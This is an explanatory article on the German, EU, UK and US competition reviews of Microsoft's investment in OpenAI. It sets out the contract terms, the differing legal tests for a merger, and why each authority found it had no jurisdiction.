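# Antitrust and merger reviews of Microsoft's investment in OpenAI in the US, UK, EU and Germany

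## The investment, and why it mattered whether it was a merger

Microsoft is an American company that makes Windows and Office and, through its Azure business, is one of the world's largest sellers of cloud computing. OpenAI began in San Francisco in 2015 as a non-profit research organisation and now develops the GPT family of AI models and the chatbot ChatGPT. Since 2019 the two companies have had a partnership in which Microsoft provides money and computing capacity, and OpenAI provides technology and a share of its revenue. Between 2023 and 2025 competition authorities in Germany, the European Union and the United Kingdom each examined whether the partnership counted as a merger they had the power to review. Each concluded that it did not, and none decided whether it harmed competition. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) also studied the partnership but did not rule on its legality.

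It was hard to tell whether the investment was a merger because Microsoft bought a claim on OpenAI's future profits and signed long-term contracts with it, rather than buying the company. The two companies have rewritten those contracts repeatedly.

### What Microsoft put in and what it received

The fullest public account of the early terms is *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), the decision that closed the inquiry by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). The CMA redacted two of the sums and several of the contractual rights at the companies' request. The later terms come from the companies' announcements.

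| Date | Microsoft's money | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | $1 billion | Microsoft becomes OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and gains a right to appoint a director to the non-profit's board |
| March 2021 | Not published; about $2 billion by subtraction | OpenAI gains some freedom to sell the resulting technology itself |
| January 2023 | $10 billion | New agreements run to 2030 and contain no right to appoint a director |
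| October 2024 | Not published; part of a $6.6 billion round | Thrive Capital, SoftBank and Nvidia also invest |
| January 2025 | None announced | For new computing capacity, a right of first refusal replaces exclusivity |
| October 2025 | None announced | Microsoft's interest becomes about 27% of a restructured company; the right of first refusal ends |
| 27 April 2026 | None announced | Microsoft's licence becomes non-exclusive; OpenAI may sell on any cloud |

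The CMA put the investments up to 2023 at $13 billion, which leaves about $2 billion for 2021. That total includes money Microsoft had committed but not yet paid. Game Industry Library (2026), summarising one of Microsoft's quarterly filings, reported funding commitments of $13 billion, of which Microsoft had paid $11.7 billion by the end of 2025, almost three years after the largest of the deals.

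Microsoft's investment entitled it, first of all, to a capped return. OpenAI had created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 in which each investor could earn up to a set multiple of its stake, with anything beyond that going to the non-profit. Microsoft could vote in the subsidiary only on matters where a financial investor normally wants protection. The non-profit continued to manage the subsidiary through a company it wholly owned.

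Microsoft also had no seat on the board. The 2019 and 2021 agreements allowed it to appoint a director of the non-profit, but it never did, and the 2023 agreements removed that right. From December 2023 to July 2024, it could send a non-voting observer. The governance clauses alone made Microsoft look like a large but fairly passive shareholder.

The supply contracts give a different impression. Training and running a modern AI model takes large numbers of specialised chips, linked together in data centres. Until January 2025, OpenAI could get this computing capacity, or compute, only from Microsoft, whether for research, its own products or its API (the interface through which other firms' software uses OpenAI's models). The contracts required Microsoft to build a series of supercomputers and OpenAI to buy them.

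Microsoft also held an exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology. OpenAI kept the same rights for itself, so both companies could sell products built on the same models. OpenAI had to host all of its models and services on Azure. The licence did not cover artificial general intelligence (AGI). When the partnership began, OpenAI (2019) described AGI as a system able to master a field to world-expert level, and to master more fields than any one human. A good deal of money depended on when a product met that description, which is hard to determine exactly.

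Each company also paid the other a share of what it earned from the technology. OpenAI still chose which models to develop and what research to pursue. The agreements provided for regular contact between senior people at the two companies.

### How the terms loosened

Microsoft (2025) announced in January that it would give up exclusivity over new computing capacity in return for a right of first refusal, so OpenAI could use other suppliers only for capacity that Microsoft declined to provide. OpenAI's API stayed on Azure. Microsoft also agreed that OpenAI could build additional capacity, mainly for research and training. This allowed OpenAI to pursue Stargate, a data-centre venture with SoftBank, Oracle and the investment company MGX that planned to spend an initial $100 billion.

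In October 2025, OpenAI reached a new agreement with Microsoft and turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company with ordinary shares whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. Microsoft (2025) valued its holding at about $135 billion, or roughly 27% of the company after counting employees' and other investors' interests. Without OpenAI's recent funding rounds, it would have held 32.5%. Microsoft lost its right of first refusal on OpenAI's compute, but OpenAI promised to buy a further $250 billion of Azure services. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products now ran to 2032 and included models developed after AGI. If OpenAI declared that it had reached AGI, an independent panel of experts would have to verify the claim. Microsoft also became free to pursue AGI alone or with other partners.

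Exclusivity over sales lasted a few months longer, though a deal with Amazon, Microsoft's main rival in cloud computing, put it under some strain. In February 2026 Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI and to distribute its business platform, Frontier, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI’s technology*. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Microsoft maintained that its own terms had not changed. It said that its licence was still exclusive and that Azure would still host every "stateless" API call (one handled without keeping a record of earlier requests), even for customers who came through Amazon.

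That position changed on 27 April 2026, when OpenAI (2026) announced a new agreement with Microsoft. OpenAI can now serve all its products on any cloud, although they normally appear on Azure first. Microsoft keeps its licence until 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. In return, Microsoft has stopped paying OpenAI a share of revenue, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026). OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft until 2030, up to a total cap, and the payments no longer depend on whether AGI arrives.

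The relationship has not shrunk under the looser terms. Bishop (2026) reported in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion of revenue in the quarter ending 30 September 2026, about 11% of Microsoft's total and more than it made from Xbox. In its annual report for the year to June 2026, Microsoft (2026) accounted for its main OpenAI holding by the equity method, which accountants generally use when an investor has significant influence over a company but does not control it. Competition lawyers had been arguing over much the same distinction, with their own definitions and more at stake.

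### Merger control, and what it leaves out

Merger control law lets an authority review, and if necessary block, deals that bring two businesses under common ownership, control or, in some countries, influence. The authority considers four questions in turn.

1. Is there a qualifying link between the companies? An outright purchase always qualifies. Below that, countries draw the line in different places. The EU requires control on a lasting basis, meaning a lasting ability to exercise decisive influence over the other company. Germany accepts a "material competitive influence", which requires less than control. The UK's lowest level is material influence, the ability to influence a company's policy materially without determining it.
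2. Does the deal meet the thresholds? These usually concern turnover, and they keep small or distant deals out of the system. The UK has an alternative test, which the companies meet if together they supply more than 25% of some product or service.
3. Is the deal in time? The CMA has four months to send a completed merger for in-depth investigation, counting from the merger itself or from the point at which the important facts came out, whichever is later. Germany and the EU rely on notification instead: the parties must file a qualifying deal and wait for approval before they complete it.
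4. Would the deal harm competition?

The first three questions settle jurisdiction, the authority's legal power to review the deal. If the answer to any of them is no, the authority stops and never reaches the question about harm. "This is not a merger we can review" and "this merger is harmless" are therefore very different conclusions, though headlines often run them together. (American law is less strict about the link. The Clayton Act of 1914 covers the purchase of any part of another company's shares if the effect may be to lessen competition substantially, whether or not the buyer gains control.)

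Even if an authority has no jurisdiction to review a deal as a merger, it can still apply the conduct rules, which ban anticompetitive agreements between companies and the abuse of market power. In the EU these are Articles 101 and 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, and in the US chiefly the Sherman Act of 1890. Germany and the UK have their own equivalents. One advantage of these rules is that no short deadline runs from the day of the deal, so an authority can examine an exclusivity clause years after the companies signed it.

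Conduct rules are slower and narrower than merger control. In a merger review, the authority considers what the combined businesses would be able and inclined to do, and it can stop the deal before they do it. In a conduct case, it has to prove that a particular agreement or practice breaks the law. To prove an abuse, it must first show that the company has market power, which is hard in a young market where the leader may change within a year. Conduct cases often take several years, and the authority may end up striking down a clause and imposing a fine while leaving the investment in place.

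An invented case shows how a deal can fall between the two. Suppose a supermarket chain provides most of the money for a small coffee roaster whose coffee has become the most popular in the country. The chain gets 30% of the profits but no seat on the board. By contract, the roaster must use the chain's roasting plant for ten years, and no other supermarket may stock the coffee.

A merger authority that can act only when an investor gains control looks at the votes and the board, finds that the roaster's founders still run the company, and ends its review. A conduct authority looks at the exclusivity clause. The chain has a fifth of the grocery market and other good coffees are on sale, so the authority cannot show that rival supermarkets are losing enough business for the clause to be illegal. Both conclusions may be legally correct, but the roaster can hardly oppose the owner of the only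 plant it may use, and the chain has less reason to launch a competing coffee because it earns money on every bag the roaster sells. No authority has weighed the investment and the contracts together.

The result could change if the test for the link required only material influence. An authority might well find such influence in the roasting contract, and could then examine the whole arrangement if the thresholds were met and the deadline had not passed.

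There are decent reasons for leaving such a gap. Most minority investments do no harm, and young companies would find it harder to raise money if every investor with a supply contract had to wait for an authority's approval. The CMA accepted that partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers can give the developers scarce resources and bring their models to market sooner. But it worried that Microsoft might restrict access to OpenAI's leading models for rivals in markets where Microsoft was already strong, such as cloud services and office software (foreclosure). Whether an authority could examine that concern under merger law depended on how much power over OpenAI the contracts had given Microsoft, and on when Microsoft had acquired that power.

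Germany's Federal Cartel Office took up the question first, in 2023. The CMA opened its inquiry on 8 December 2023, three weeks after OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. The company reinstated him within days. The European Commission announced on 9 January 2024 that it was checking whether EU merger law applied, and the FTC began its study of AI partnerships on 25 January.

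## Influence, control and the duty to notify: the German and EU findings

Germany's Federal Cartel Office, the Bundeskartellamt, and the European Commission both concluded that they could not review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI as a merger. The Bundeskartellamt found that Microsoft had enough influence over OpenAI for such a review, but had acquired it before OpenAI did much business in Germany. The Commission found that Microsoft had never acquired enough power over OpenAI.

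### Two definitions of a merger

EU and German law both use "concentration" for any link between companies that counts as a merger. Under Article 3 of the EU Merger Regulation, a concentration arises when independent companies merge or when one company acquires lasting control of another. Control means decisive influence, whether or not the investor has used it, and can come from shares, contracts or "any other means", alone or in combination.

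A company can gain control of another without buying shares. The Commission's 2008 guidance on jurisdiction accepts that economic dependence can amount to control in exceptional cases, for example where a very important long-term supply contract is combined with structural links between the companies. But the influence must still be decisive, meaning that the investor can determine the other company's strategy or at least block it.

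Section 37 of the German Competition Act covers more than control. Chambers' *Merger Control 2023* (2023) explains that an investor creates a concentration when it reaches 25% or 50% of another company's capital or voting rights. A catch-all covers any other link, including a smaller holding, that lets one company directly or indirectly exercise a material competitive influence over another. It is enough that the investor can influence the company's commercial policy and so affect how it competes, even if the founders still run the company and make the final decisions.

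### Germany: enough influence, acquired too early

The Bundeskartellamt examined the partnership in 2023 (case B6-34/23) without announcing it. It reached its decision on 23 September, according to the landing page for its *Case summary of 15 November 2023* (2023), and published the result on 15 November, two days before OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman.

The companies had a duty to notify only if two conditions were met. One was that the link between them was a concentration. In *Cooperation between Microsoft and OpenAI currently not subject to merger control*, the Bundeskartellamt found that it was. It assumed that Microsoft had gained material competitive influence in 2019, or at the latest when the partnership deepened in 2021. It noted that the first $1 billion was already part of a wider partnership that gave Microsoft access to OpenAI's technology.

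The other question was whether the deal met the transaction value threshold in Section 35(1a) of the Competition Act. Germany introduced this threshold in 2017 to catch expensive purchases of companies that do not yet have much revenue, such as a start-up that a large rival buys in order to shut it down (a "killer acquisition"). CMS's *German federal court confirms FCO's interpretation of transaction value thresholds* lists five conditions, all of which a deal must meet:

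- the parties' combined worldwide turnover exceeds €500 million;
- one party's turnover in Germany exceeds €50 million;
- no other party's turnover in Germany exceeds €17.5 million (if it did, the ordinary turnover test would apply);
- the value of the transaction exceeds €400 million;
- the target is active in Germany to a significant extent.

The two German turnover figures were lower when Microsoft first invested, at €25 million and €5 million according to PYMNTS's *The Transaction Value Threshold in Germany*. The change makes no difference here, because Microsoft alone meets the turnover conditions under either version. Each of its three main investments was also worth far more than €400 million, and even the first was worth roughly €900 million at the exchange rate then. The remaining, fifth condition was substantial activity in Germany, which the Bundeskartellamt found OpenAI did not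 have until 2023.

By then Microsoft was investing another $10 billion, so the Bundeskartellamt had to consider whether the new deal was a separate concentration. Under Section 37(2), companies that are already linked can bring about a second concentration only if they substantially strengthen the link. The authority examined how the contractual and economic terms had developed and concluded that the link had not deepened in any way that mattered for competition.

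| | July 2019 | March 2021 | January 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's investment | $1 billion | About $2 billion | $10 billion |
| Worth more than €400 million? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| New or deeper influence? | Probably | Yes, if not already in 2019 | No |
| Substantial activity in Germany? | No | No | From 2023 |
| Duty to notify? | No | No | No |

The finding in the 2023 column is surprising because Microsoft invested $10 billion, ten times as much as before, without gaining more influence. The authority's announcement did not list the terms it had compared, but its conclusion fits what the CMA later published about the contracts. Microsoft was already OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, and the 2023 agreements removed its right to appoint a director.

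Andreas Mundt, the Bundeskartellamt's president, promised to review the case again if Microsoft increased its influence. A law firm predicted in a note on LexBlog that another review would come soon, because OpenAI now had a substantial German business and the market expected Microsoft to become more involved.

The authority also pointed out that, because it did not regard Microsoft and OpenAI as affiliated companies, their cooperation still had to comply with the conduct rules of competition law, like any agreement between independent firms. In September 2024 the Bundeskartellamt (2024) gained a stronger power over Microsoft by placing the whole company under special abuse control for five years, under a provision for companies of "paramount significance for competition across markets". It had not decided at that point whether to investigate any particular practice.

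### The same threshold, tested on Inflection

Microsoft's next large AI deal failed to meet the same condition, although this time the influence was recent. The deal involved Inflection, an American start-up founded in 2022 with a chatbot called Pi. In March 2024 Microsoft hired almost all of Inflection's employees and obtained rights to its main intellectual property. Competition lawyers use the term "acqui-hire" for a deal in which the buyer takes on a company's staff without buying its shares.

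Seven EU member states had asked the Commission to examine the deal. On 3 September 2024, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about the biotechnology company Illumina that national authorities could not refer deals they had no power to review themselves. The seven states then withdrew their requests, and the Commission announced on 18 September that it would take no decision. That left the Bundeskartellamt to decide whether Germany could review the deal.

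The Bundeskartellamt's *Taking over employees may be subject to merger control in Germany* (29 November 2024) treated the hiring and the agreements on financing and intellectual property as one transaction. Together they amounted to a de facto takeover and therefore a concentration. The transaction's value exceeded €400 million, but the authority closed the case because Pi had too few users in Germany.

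Mundt presented the outcome as evidence that German law could reach unconventional takeovers. The definition of a concentration does cover them, which the law firm Noerr welcomed in *Aqui hire the Microsoft Inflection case and its implications*. But the outcome is less encouraging about the threshold. In OpenAI's case, one could blame the timing, because Microsoft had invested years before there was a popular product. Inflection already had a product and a buyer willing to pay a high price for its staff and technology, yet the Bundeskartellamt still could not review the deal, which it had itself called a takeover.

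### Should the local condition stay?

Critics of the local condition can argue that it can miss investments in young companies. An investor is likely to get the most influence for its money when a company has few other sources of funding, and at that stage the company may have no customers in Germany or anywhere else. Once it has millions of customers, the link with the investor is years old, and the authority can act only if the investor strengthens it. The value threshold was meant to catch deals involving companies whose competitive potential does not yet show in their sales, so also requiring substantial activity in Germany partly defeats its purpose.

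Two main arguments support keeping the condition. First, Germany needs some reason to review a deal between two American companies. German competition law applies to conduct abroad only where it has effects in Germany (the "effects doctrine" discussed by Sauermann and Pape), and such effects are hard to show without German customers. Second, companies need to know in advance whether they must notify, because completing a notifiable deal before approval can lead to a fine. A company can count its present German users but can only guess how many it will have in three years.

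German lawmakers have weighed these arguments before. The original draft of the 2017 law explicitly covered targets that would become active in Germany only later. The government's September 2016 proposal was narrower. It substantially cut back the local requirement and raised the value threshold from €350 million to €400 million, according to *Government Proposal Amends Local Nexus Requirement for New Transaction Value Threshold* (Berg, 2016). Parliament never adopted the wording on future activity.

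The courts have since loosened the condition. In November 2022, a year before the OpenAI announcement, the Higher Regional Court in Düsseldorf held that the Bundeskartellamt had no power to review Meta's purchase of Kustomer, a customer-service software company, because Kustomer had no substantial activities in Germany. The Federal Court of Justice disagreed in June 2025. According to Mondaq's *German court clarifies scope of substantial domestic operations*, Kustomer earned its revenue only from business customers, but those businesses uploaded data about their own customers. The court accepted that the possible use of data about people in Germany was a sufficient connection, and excluded only targets with marginal German activity.

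This helps the authority more than it helps companies that want a clear rule. Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* (2026) says it is unclear how to measure substantial activity in cases that do not involve data processing. Mundt long thought the threshold sufficient but now favours a limited "call-in" power to demand notification of deals below the thresholds, according to Chambers' *Phase zero what will change under the German competition law reform*.

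The federal government instead proposes to change the threshold. Its bill of 14 August 2026, the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Zwölften Gesetzes zur Änderung des Gesetzes gegen Wettbewerbsbeschränkungen* (2026), cites Microsoft/OpenAI and Microsoft/Inflection as deals that the Bundeskartellamt could not examine. Under the new Section 35, a target would meet the requirement of local activity if it "is expected to" become substantially active in Germany. The value threshold would stay at €400 million. The change is one of two suggested by the Monopolies Commission, an official advisory body. The other was to drop the requirement of local activity altogether.

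The German government expects the wider wording to cover only about two more deals a year. To limit the burden, companies could first submit a short notice, and the authority would have two weeks to say whether it wanted a full notification. But BDI, the main industry federation, warns in *12. Amendment to the German Act Against Restraints of Competition (GWB)* that the change creates new uncertainties. Austria introduced its own value threshold at the same time as Germany. In contrast to the German change, its Supreme Court ruled in March 2025 that future activity does not count (Noerr, *12th Amendment to the German Competition Act*, 2026).

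It is doubtful whether the new wording would have caught the OpenAI deal that helped inspire it. The explanatory notes limit the forecast to two years in most cases and three to five years at most, and they exclude market entries that are merely conceivable. When Microsoft invested in July 2019, ChatGPT was more than three years away, and nobody could have reliably forecast its German users.

The March 2021 deal is a closer case, because OpenAI's German activities became substantial about two years later. But if Microsoft already had material competitive influence in 2019, the 2021 deal would count as a new merger only if it substantially strengthened the link. In 2023 the Bundeskartellamt did not need to decide whether Microsoft gained this influence in 2019 or 2021. Under the new law, the companies' duty to notify could depend on the answer.

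The Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, scheduled the bill's first reading for 24 September 2026. Jeglinski (2026) reported in *Unterschiedliche Auffassungen zur Kartellrechtsnovelle* that the experts who testified at a hearing in October disagreed about the reform.

### The EU: no control on a lasting basis

The Commission started from the stricter definition and did not need to consider where OpenAI's customers were. It announced its check on 9 January 2024, according to Table.Media's *EU to examine Microsoft’s partnership with OpenAI* (2024).

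Three weeks later a group of civil society organisations urged the Commission to go ahead. ICCL's *Submission to European Commission on Microsoft-OpenAI “partnership” merger inquiry* (2024) built on the group's similar paper to the CMA, and devoted one of its four parts to showing that Microsoft's investment gave it "significant influence" over OpenAI. Such influence might well be enough under British or German law, but not under the EU's stricter test.

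In April, Stolton (2024) reported in *Microsoft’s $13 billion deal with OpenAI falls short of a takeover* that, according to people familiar with the matter, the Commission would not open a formal investigation because Microsoft did not control OpenAI's direction. Margrethe Vestager, then the competition commissioner, confirmed this in a speech on 28 June. SiliconANGLE (2024) quoted her as saying that the key question was whether Microsoft had acquired "control on a lasting basis". After a thorough review, the Commission had concluded that Microsoft had not.

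The EU finding is hard to assess because the check never became a formal investigation and so did not end in a reasoned decision like the one the CMA published in 2025. The governance terms support the finding, since they gave Microsoft little formal power. But OpenAI depended on Microsoft for its computing capacity, and under the Commission's own guidance such dependence can confer control. Vestager's brief public explanation did not make clear why the supply contracts did not lead to a different finding.

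A Microsoft spokesman thanked the Commission for concluding that the partnership "does not give Microsoft control over the company". Vestager was more guarded. PYMNTS quoted her as saying, "we are closing this chapter, but the story is not over".

In the same speech, she moved the matter from merger control to the conduct rules. The Commission had sent questions in March to large companies active in AI, including Microsoft, Google, Facebook and TikTok. It was now requesting more information about Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI to find out whether "certain exclusivity clauses" could harm competitors, according to ABC News' *European Union's competition boss signals fresh AI scrutiny for Microsoft-OpenAI deal*. Fortune's *EU to grill Microsoft rivals about OpenAI investment* (2024) reported that the Commission's questions went to Microsoft's rivals, among others.

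Requests like these are preliminary and do not commit the Commission to opening a case. It is unclear what the Commission did with the answers. The companies have since dropped most of the clauses themselves. It is also unclear whether the EU's questions contributed to that, since OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to want more suppliers and outlets.

### After the 2025 recapitalisation

OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 reopened the question of whether merger control applies to Microsoft's investment, at least in Germany. Microsoft's old profit rights had been hard to express as a percentage stake, though press reports often put it at 49%. Its new holding of about 27% is above the 25% threshold for a concentration under German law. OpenAI's German business was also no longer too small for merger control to apply.

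The two companies already had a link, so the recapitalisation counts only if it substantially strengthened that link. Microsoft would have a good argument that it did not, because the company exchanged one financial interest for another and, in the same deal, lost its right of first refusal over OpenAI's computing capacity. But ordinary shares can carry votes that the old profit rights did not, and Mundt had promised to look again if Microsoft's influence grew.

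No renewed German review is publicly known. When the Bundeskartellamt published its annual report in June 2026, *Bundeskartellamt nimmt Apple und Amazon weiter ins Visier* (Nicolas, 2026) listed the authority's central cases as those against Amazon, Apple, Google, Temu and Vodafone. The government's August bill still described Microsoft/OpenAI as a deal that had escaped examination.

The case for a new review is weaker under EU law. A 27% holding gives control only if it comes with special rights, or if the other shareholders are so scattered that 27% is usually enough to win a shareholder vote. OpenAI has several other large investors, and it depends on Microsoft less than it did in 2024, when the Commission found no control.

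## A change from influence to control: the UK finding

The UK test for a merger is much easier to meet than the EU's, and the CMA had no doubt that Microsoft had enough influence over OpenAI to meet it. But Microsoft had gained that influence in 2019, too long ago for the CMA to review. The CMA could act only if Microsoft had since taken control of OpenAI. On 5 March 2025, after 15 months, it decided that Microsoft had not. It published its full reasons, with redactions, on 15 April.

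### Three levels of control

Under the Enterprise Act 2002, control comes in three levels.

| Level | What the investor can do |
|---|---|
| Material influence | Affect the company's policy, for example by vetoing proposals, without determining it |
| De facto control | Determine the company's policy in practice, without a controlling shareholding |
| Controlling interest | Outvote all the other owners |

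"Policy" here covers how the company competes, including its strategy and commercial aims.

According to Willkie's *Government proposes reset of the UK's competition regime* (2026), a 25% stake is generally enough to reach the lowest level, and a smaller one can be enough if it comes with something like a board seat. In an earlier inquiry into Microsoft's partnership with Mistral, a French AI developer, the CMA said that compute commitments and distribution agreements could also create influence or control if they made the developer dependent on its partner.

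A rise from one level to the next can count as a new merger. Suppose an investor buys 20% of a brewery and takes a board seat. Together, these may give it material influence. If it later holds 40% and the other owners rarely vote, it may have de facto control. Above 50%, it has a controlling interest. The CMA can review each step.

The two lower levels are hard to tell apart. The CMA accepts that there is no "bright line" between them and that material influence can itself range from fairly weak to very strong.

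### The argument

The CMA's reasoning has four steps:

1. Microsoft has been able to influence OpenAI's policy materially since 2019.
2. The four-month limit for reviewing that influence expired long ago.
3. Only a rise to de facto control would therefore count as a new merger.
4. The evidence does not show that Microsoft can determine OpenAI's policy.

Microsoft accepted the first step in May 2024. This did little to weaken its position, because the deadline for reviewing influence dating from 2019 had long passed, whereas influence acquired more recently might still have been open to review. Most of the inquiry concerned the fourth step. The CMA examined the companies' internal documents as well as their submissions, and grouped the evidence into three categories: investment and governance, compute, and intellectual property and commercial rights.

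### Investment and governance

Microsoft had little formal say in how OpenAI was run, but more in practice. The CMA found regular contact between Microsoft and OpenAI's senior managers, and instances in which Microsoft used its position as the largest funder to exert "considerable influence" over commercial policy. It cited evidence from the months before the 2023 agreements and a strategy document that senior Microsoft managers prepared in August 2023. But it redacted what Microsoft did before the agreements and the option the managers were considering, so readers cannot judge how close Microsoft's influence came to control.

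Later events weakened the case that Microsoft had gained control of OpenAI. Microsoft gave up its board observer in July 2024, and the board grew from four members in December 2023 to ten by January 2025, most of them independent. OpenAI also became less dependent on Microsoft's money. Its October 2024 funding round included more than $1 billion from Thrive Capital, and it arranged a $4.4 billion credit facility with a group of banks.

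The CMA had opened the case because of events in November 2023. On 17 November the non-profit's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Two days later Microsoft announced it had hired him to lead a new AI research lab. On 20 November a large majority of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. The next morning Microsoft confirmed that it would hire any who wanted to join. That evening OpenAI's management announced Altman's return. Two directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, left the board, and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined it.

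From outside, this looked rather like an investor overruling a board. The CMA concluded that Microsoft was "an influential actor, rather than a driver of these events". The dismissal had nothing to do with Microsoft, which learned of it less than an hour before the public did. Afterwards Microsoft dealt mainly with Altman and other executives and had very little direct contact with the board. It had some say in who the new directors would be, but only through Altman, and the CMA judged that its role was not decisive. (The evidence for that last point is redacted.)

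The dismissal is probably the best evidence that Microsoft did not control OpenAI at the time, because a company that determines another's policy would expect to be told before the other's chief executive was removed.

Altman's return is harder to interpret. The CMA accepted that he might not have come back without Microsoft's active support, but pointed out that OpenAI's executives and staff had also put pressure on the board. The two pressures were partly connected, though, because the staff's threat to resign was more credible when Microsoft was ready to employ them.

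### Compute

Microsoft's supply contracts gave it more influence over OpenAI than its governance rights did. OpenAI's need for compute grew rapidly, and the CMA found that controlling the supply gave Microsoft "a means to exert significant pressure". Microsoft's actions had affected OpenAI's ability to sell its models and to work with companies that used other clouds. The CMA again redacted its description of those actions.

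The terms announced in January 2025 made OpenAI less reliant on Microsoft, which the CMA said "may reduce" Microsoft's ability to use compute against OpenAI. But important restrictions remained, and the CMA thought Microsoft could still use compute to exert a high degree of influence.

### Intellectual property and commercial rights

Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology came with contract terms that required consent for certain activities. The CMA redacted the activities, what the two companies first told it about the terms, and what it then found in their internal documents. It introduced those findings with "however", which suggests that the documents did not support what the companies had said.

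Two of its examples are partly legible. In the first half of 2023, OpenAI asked Microsoft about possibly collaborating with another software company, whose product competed with one of Microsoft's. The collaboration did not go ahead, and the other company apparently built its own product using OpenAI's API.

In the same period, Apple approached OpenAI about putting ChatGPT features into its devices. Microsoft cited the resulting partnership as proof that OpenAI was independent. But the CMA wrote only that Microsoft "seems to have been content" for the deal to go ahead, and it redacted the sentences before and after that remark. If Microsoft could have objected and chose not to, the deal is weak evidence of OpenAI's independence.

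Other examples are better evidence of OpenAI's independence. Microsoft pointed out that OpenAI had launched ChatGPT Enterprise in August 2023 in direct competition for Microsoft's business customers. In May 2024 OpenAI also announced ChatGPT features for Microsoft's OneDrive and its rival, Google Drive. The law firm Macfarlanes concludes in *Open and shut?* that concrete examples like these will be important to any company trying to show that its investor does not control it.

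### OpenAI changes its account

OpenAI at first denied that Microsoft had either material influence or de facto control, stressing that it alone decided which models to develop and how to divide its resources. In September 2024, however, it told the CMA that Microsoft had power over five critical inputs and gave examples of how Microsoft had used it. OpenAI added that it still wanted to honour the deal Microsoft had made when it first invested.

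The CMA redacted all five inputs, one of which is presumably compute, and the words OpenAI used to describe Microsoft's position. Nobody outside the inquiry can therefore tell whether OpenAI was describing strong influence or something closer to control, which was the question the CMA had to decide.

OpenAI had an interest in both accounts. At first, it stood to gain from a quick end to the inquiry. By autumn 2024, it was negotiating new compute terms with Microsoft and considering a restructuring, so a regulator worried about Microsoft's power could have been useful to it. The internal documents at least contradicted OpenAI's original claim that Microsoft had no material influence.

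### Did Microsoft ever have control?

The CMA found that Microsoft "does not currently exercise de facto control" and concluded from this that there had been no change of control. The conclusion does not quite follow, because Microsoft could have gained control in 2023 or 2024 and lost it again as OpenAI found other investors and suppliers.

The CMA relied particularly on the new compute terms, which Microsoft had announced six weeks before the decision. It did not say what it would have found without them. Stanford Law School's *AI Partnerships Beyond Control* (2025) notes that the decision relies heavily on changes after 2023, although the CMA opened the investigation late that year.

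The CMA's approach can be defended on practical grounds, because an in-depth investigation of control that had already ended would have achieved little. The evidence from November 2023 also suggests that Microsoft did not have control then. But this leaves open whether it had control during most of 2024, including the seven months when it had both a board observer and exclusivity over compute.

The firmness of the conclusion is also surprising. At this stage, the CMA needed to establish only that Microsoft might have de facto control. It ruled out even that possibility, although it found that Microsoft had a high degree of influence and admitted that it had no clear line between influence and de facto control.

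Macfarlanes suggests that the companies may have changed their terms partly in response to the inquiry. If so, the CMA helped loosen Microsoft's hold on OpenAI without having to prove anything, but companies can also escape a merger review by renegotiating while the authority is still deciding whether it has jurisdiction. OpenAI needed more compute in any case, so it is hard to know how much the inquiry contributed.

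### The earlier chances to review

The CMA had twice before decided not to investigate the partnership. In 2019 it saw no reason to investigate because the AI sector was at a much earlier stage and OpenAI was not selling anything in the UK. On 1 February 2023 Microsoft sent it a briefing note about the new agreements. The CMA again decided not to investigate, because Microsoft had probably had material influence over OpenAI since July 2019 and the new agreements had not changed that.

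Each decision is defensible by itself. Without UK sales, OpenAI would have had difficulty meeting the turnover or share of supply test in 2019. But together, the decisions meant that Microsoft's influence was not important enough to review when it was new, and by the time ChatGPT had made it important, it was too old to review. The German case ended in much the same way.

The CMA has sometimes been more flexible about the time limit. In 2024 it examined Google's partnership with Anthropic, another AI developer, more than four months after the press had widely reported Google's investments. According to the law firm Weil, the CMA argued that the latest version of a private side letter, signed that August, had restarted the time limit.

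Many of the terms between Microsoft and OpenAI were also private, but Microsoft's briefing note would have made a similar argument difficult. Counting from that note, the four months ended in June 2023, and the CMA did not open its case until December.

Microsoft's 27% holding, which dates from October 2025, does not give the CMA obvious new grounds for review either. A stake of that size normally brings material influence, which Microsoft already had. The CMA would again have to show that this influence had risen to de facto control, and OpenAI had by then become less dependent on Microsoft.

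### The concerns it did not decide

Having found no change of control, the CMA did not decide whether the partnership met the turnover or share of supply test, or whether it harmed competition. It had identified several possible harms when it opened the case:

- **Access to OpenAI's models.** Cloud providers increasingly sell AI models through their own platforms. If Microsoft kept OpenAI's models from its rivals, customers who wanted the best ones might have to choose Azure. Makers of office software might struggle to match Microsoft's Copilot.
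- **OpenAI as a customer.** Other suppliers of the specialised computing used for AI might lose the chance to sell to one of its most important buyers.
- **Competition between the partners.** Microsoft and OpenAI both develop and distribute AI models and offer chatbots. They might compete less hard with each other.

The evidence on the first of these was mixed. In a separate investigation of cloud services, the CMA had provisionally found in January 2025 that access to AI models might come to influence customers' choice of cloud provider, but was not yet a strong reason for it. Weil doubts that the CMA could have substantiated any of its concerns, given how many companies were competing to develop models. However, Weil is not a neutral observer, since it says it advised Microsoft in this investigation.

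Joel Bamford, the CMA's executive director for mergers, warned that the decision did not give the partnership a clean bill of health.

### Delay and political pressure

In January 2025, about six weeks before the decision, the government replaced the CMA's chair, Marcus Bokkerink, with an interim chair, Doug Gurr, a former Amazon UK executive. Ministers were also pressing regulators to do more for economic growth.

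Rosa Curling of the campaign group Foxglove connected the decision to Gurr's appointment. She complained to the BBC that the CMA had "sat on this decision for over a year" and then, within weeks of the appointment, decided that everything was fine, according to National Technology News' *UK competition regulator drops probe into Microsoft-OpenAI partnership*. Foxglove also called the CMA "defanged", according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Britain ends probe into Microsoft's AI deal*.

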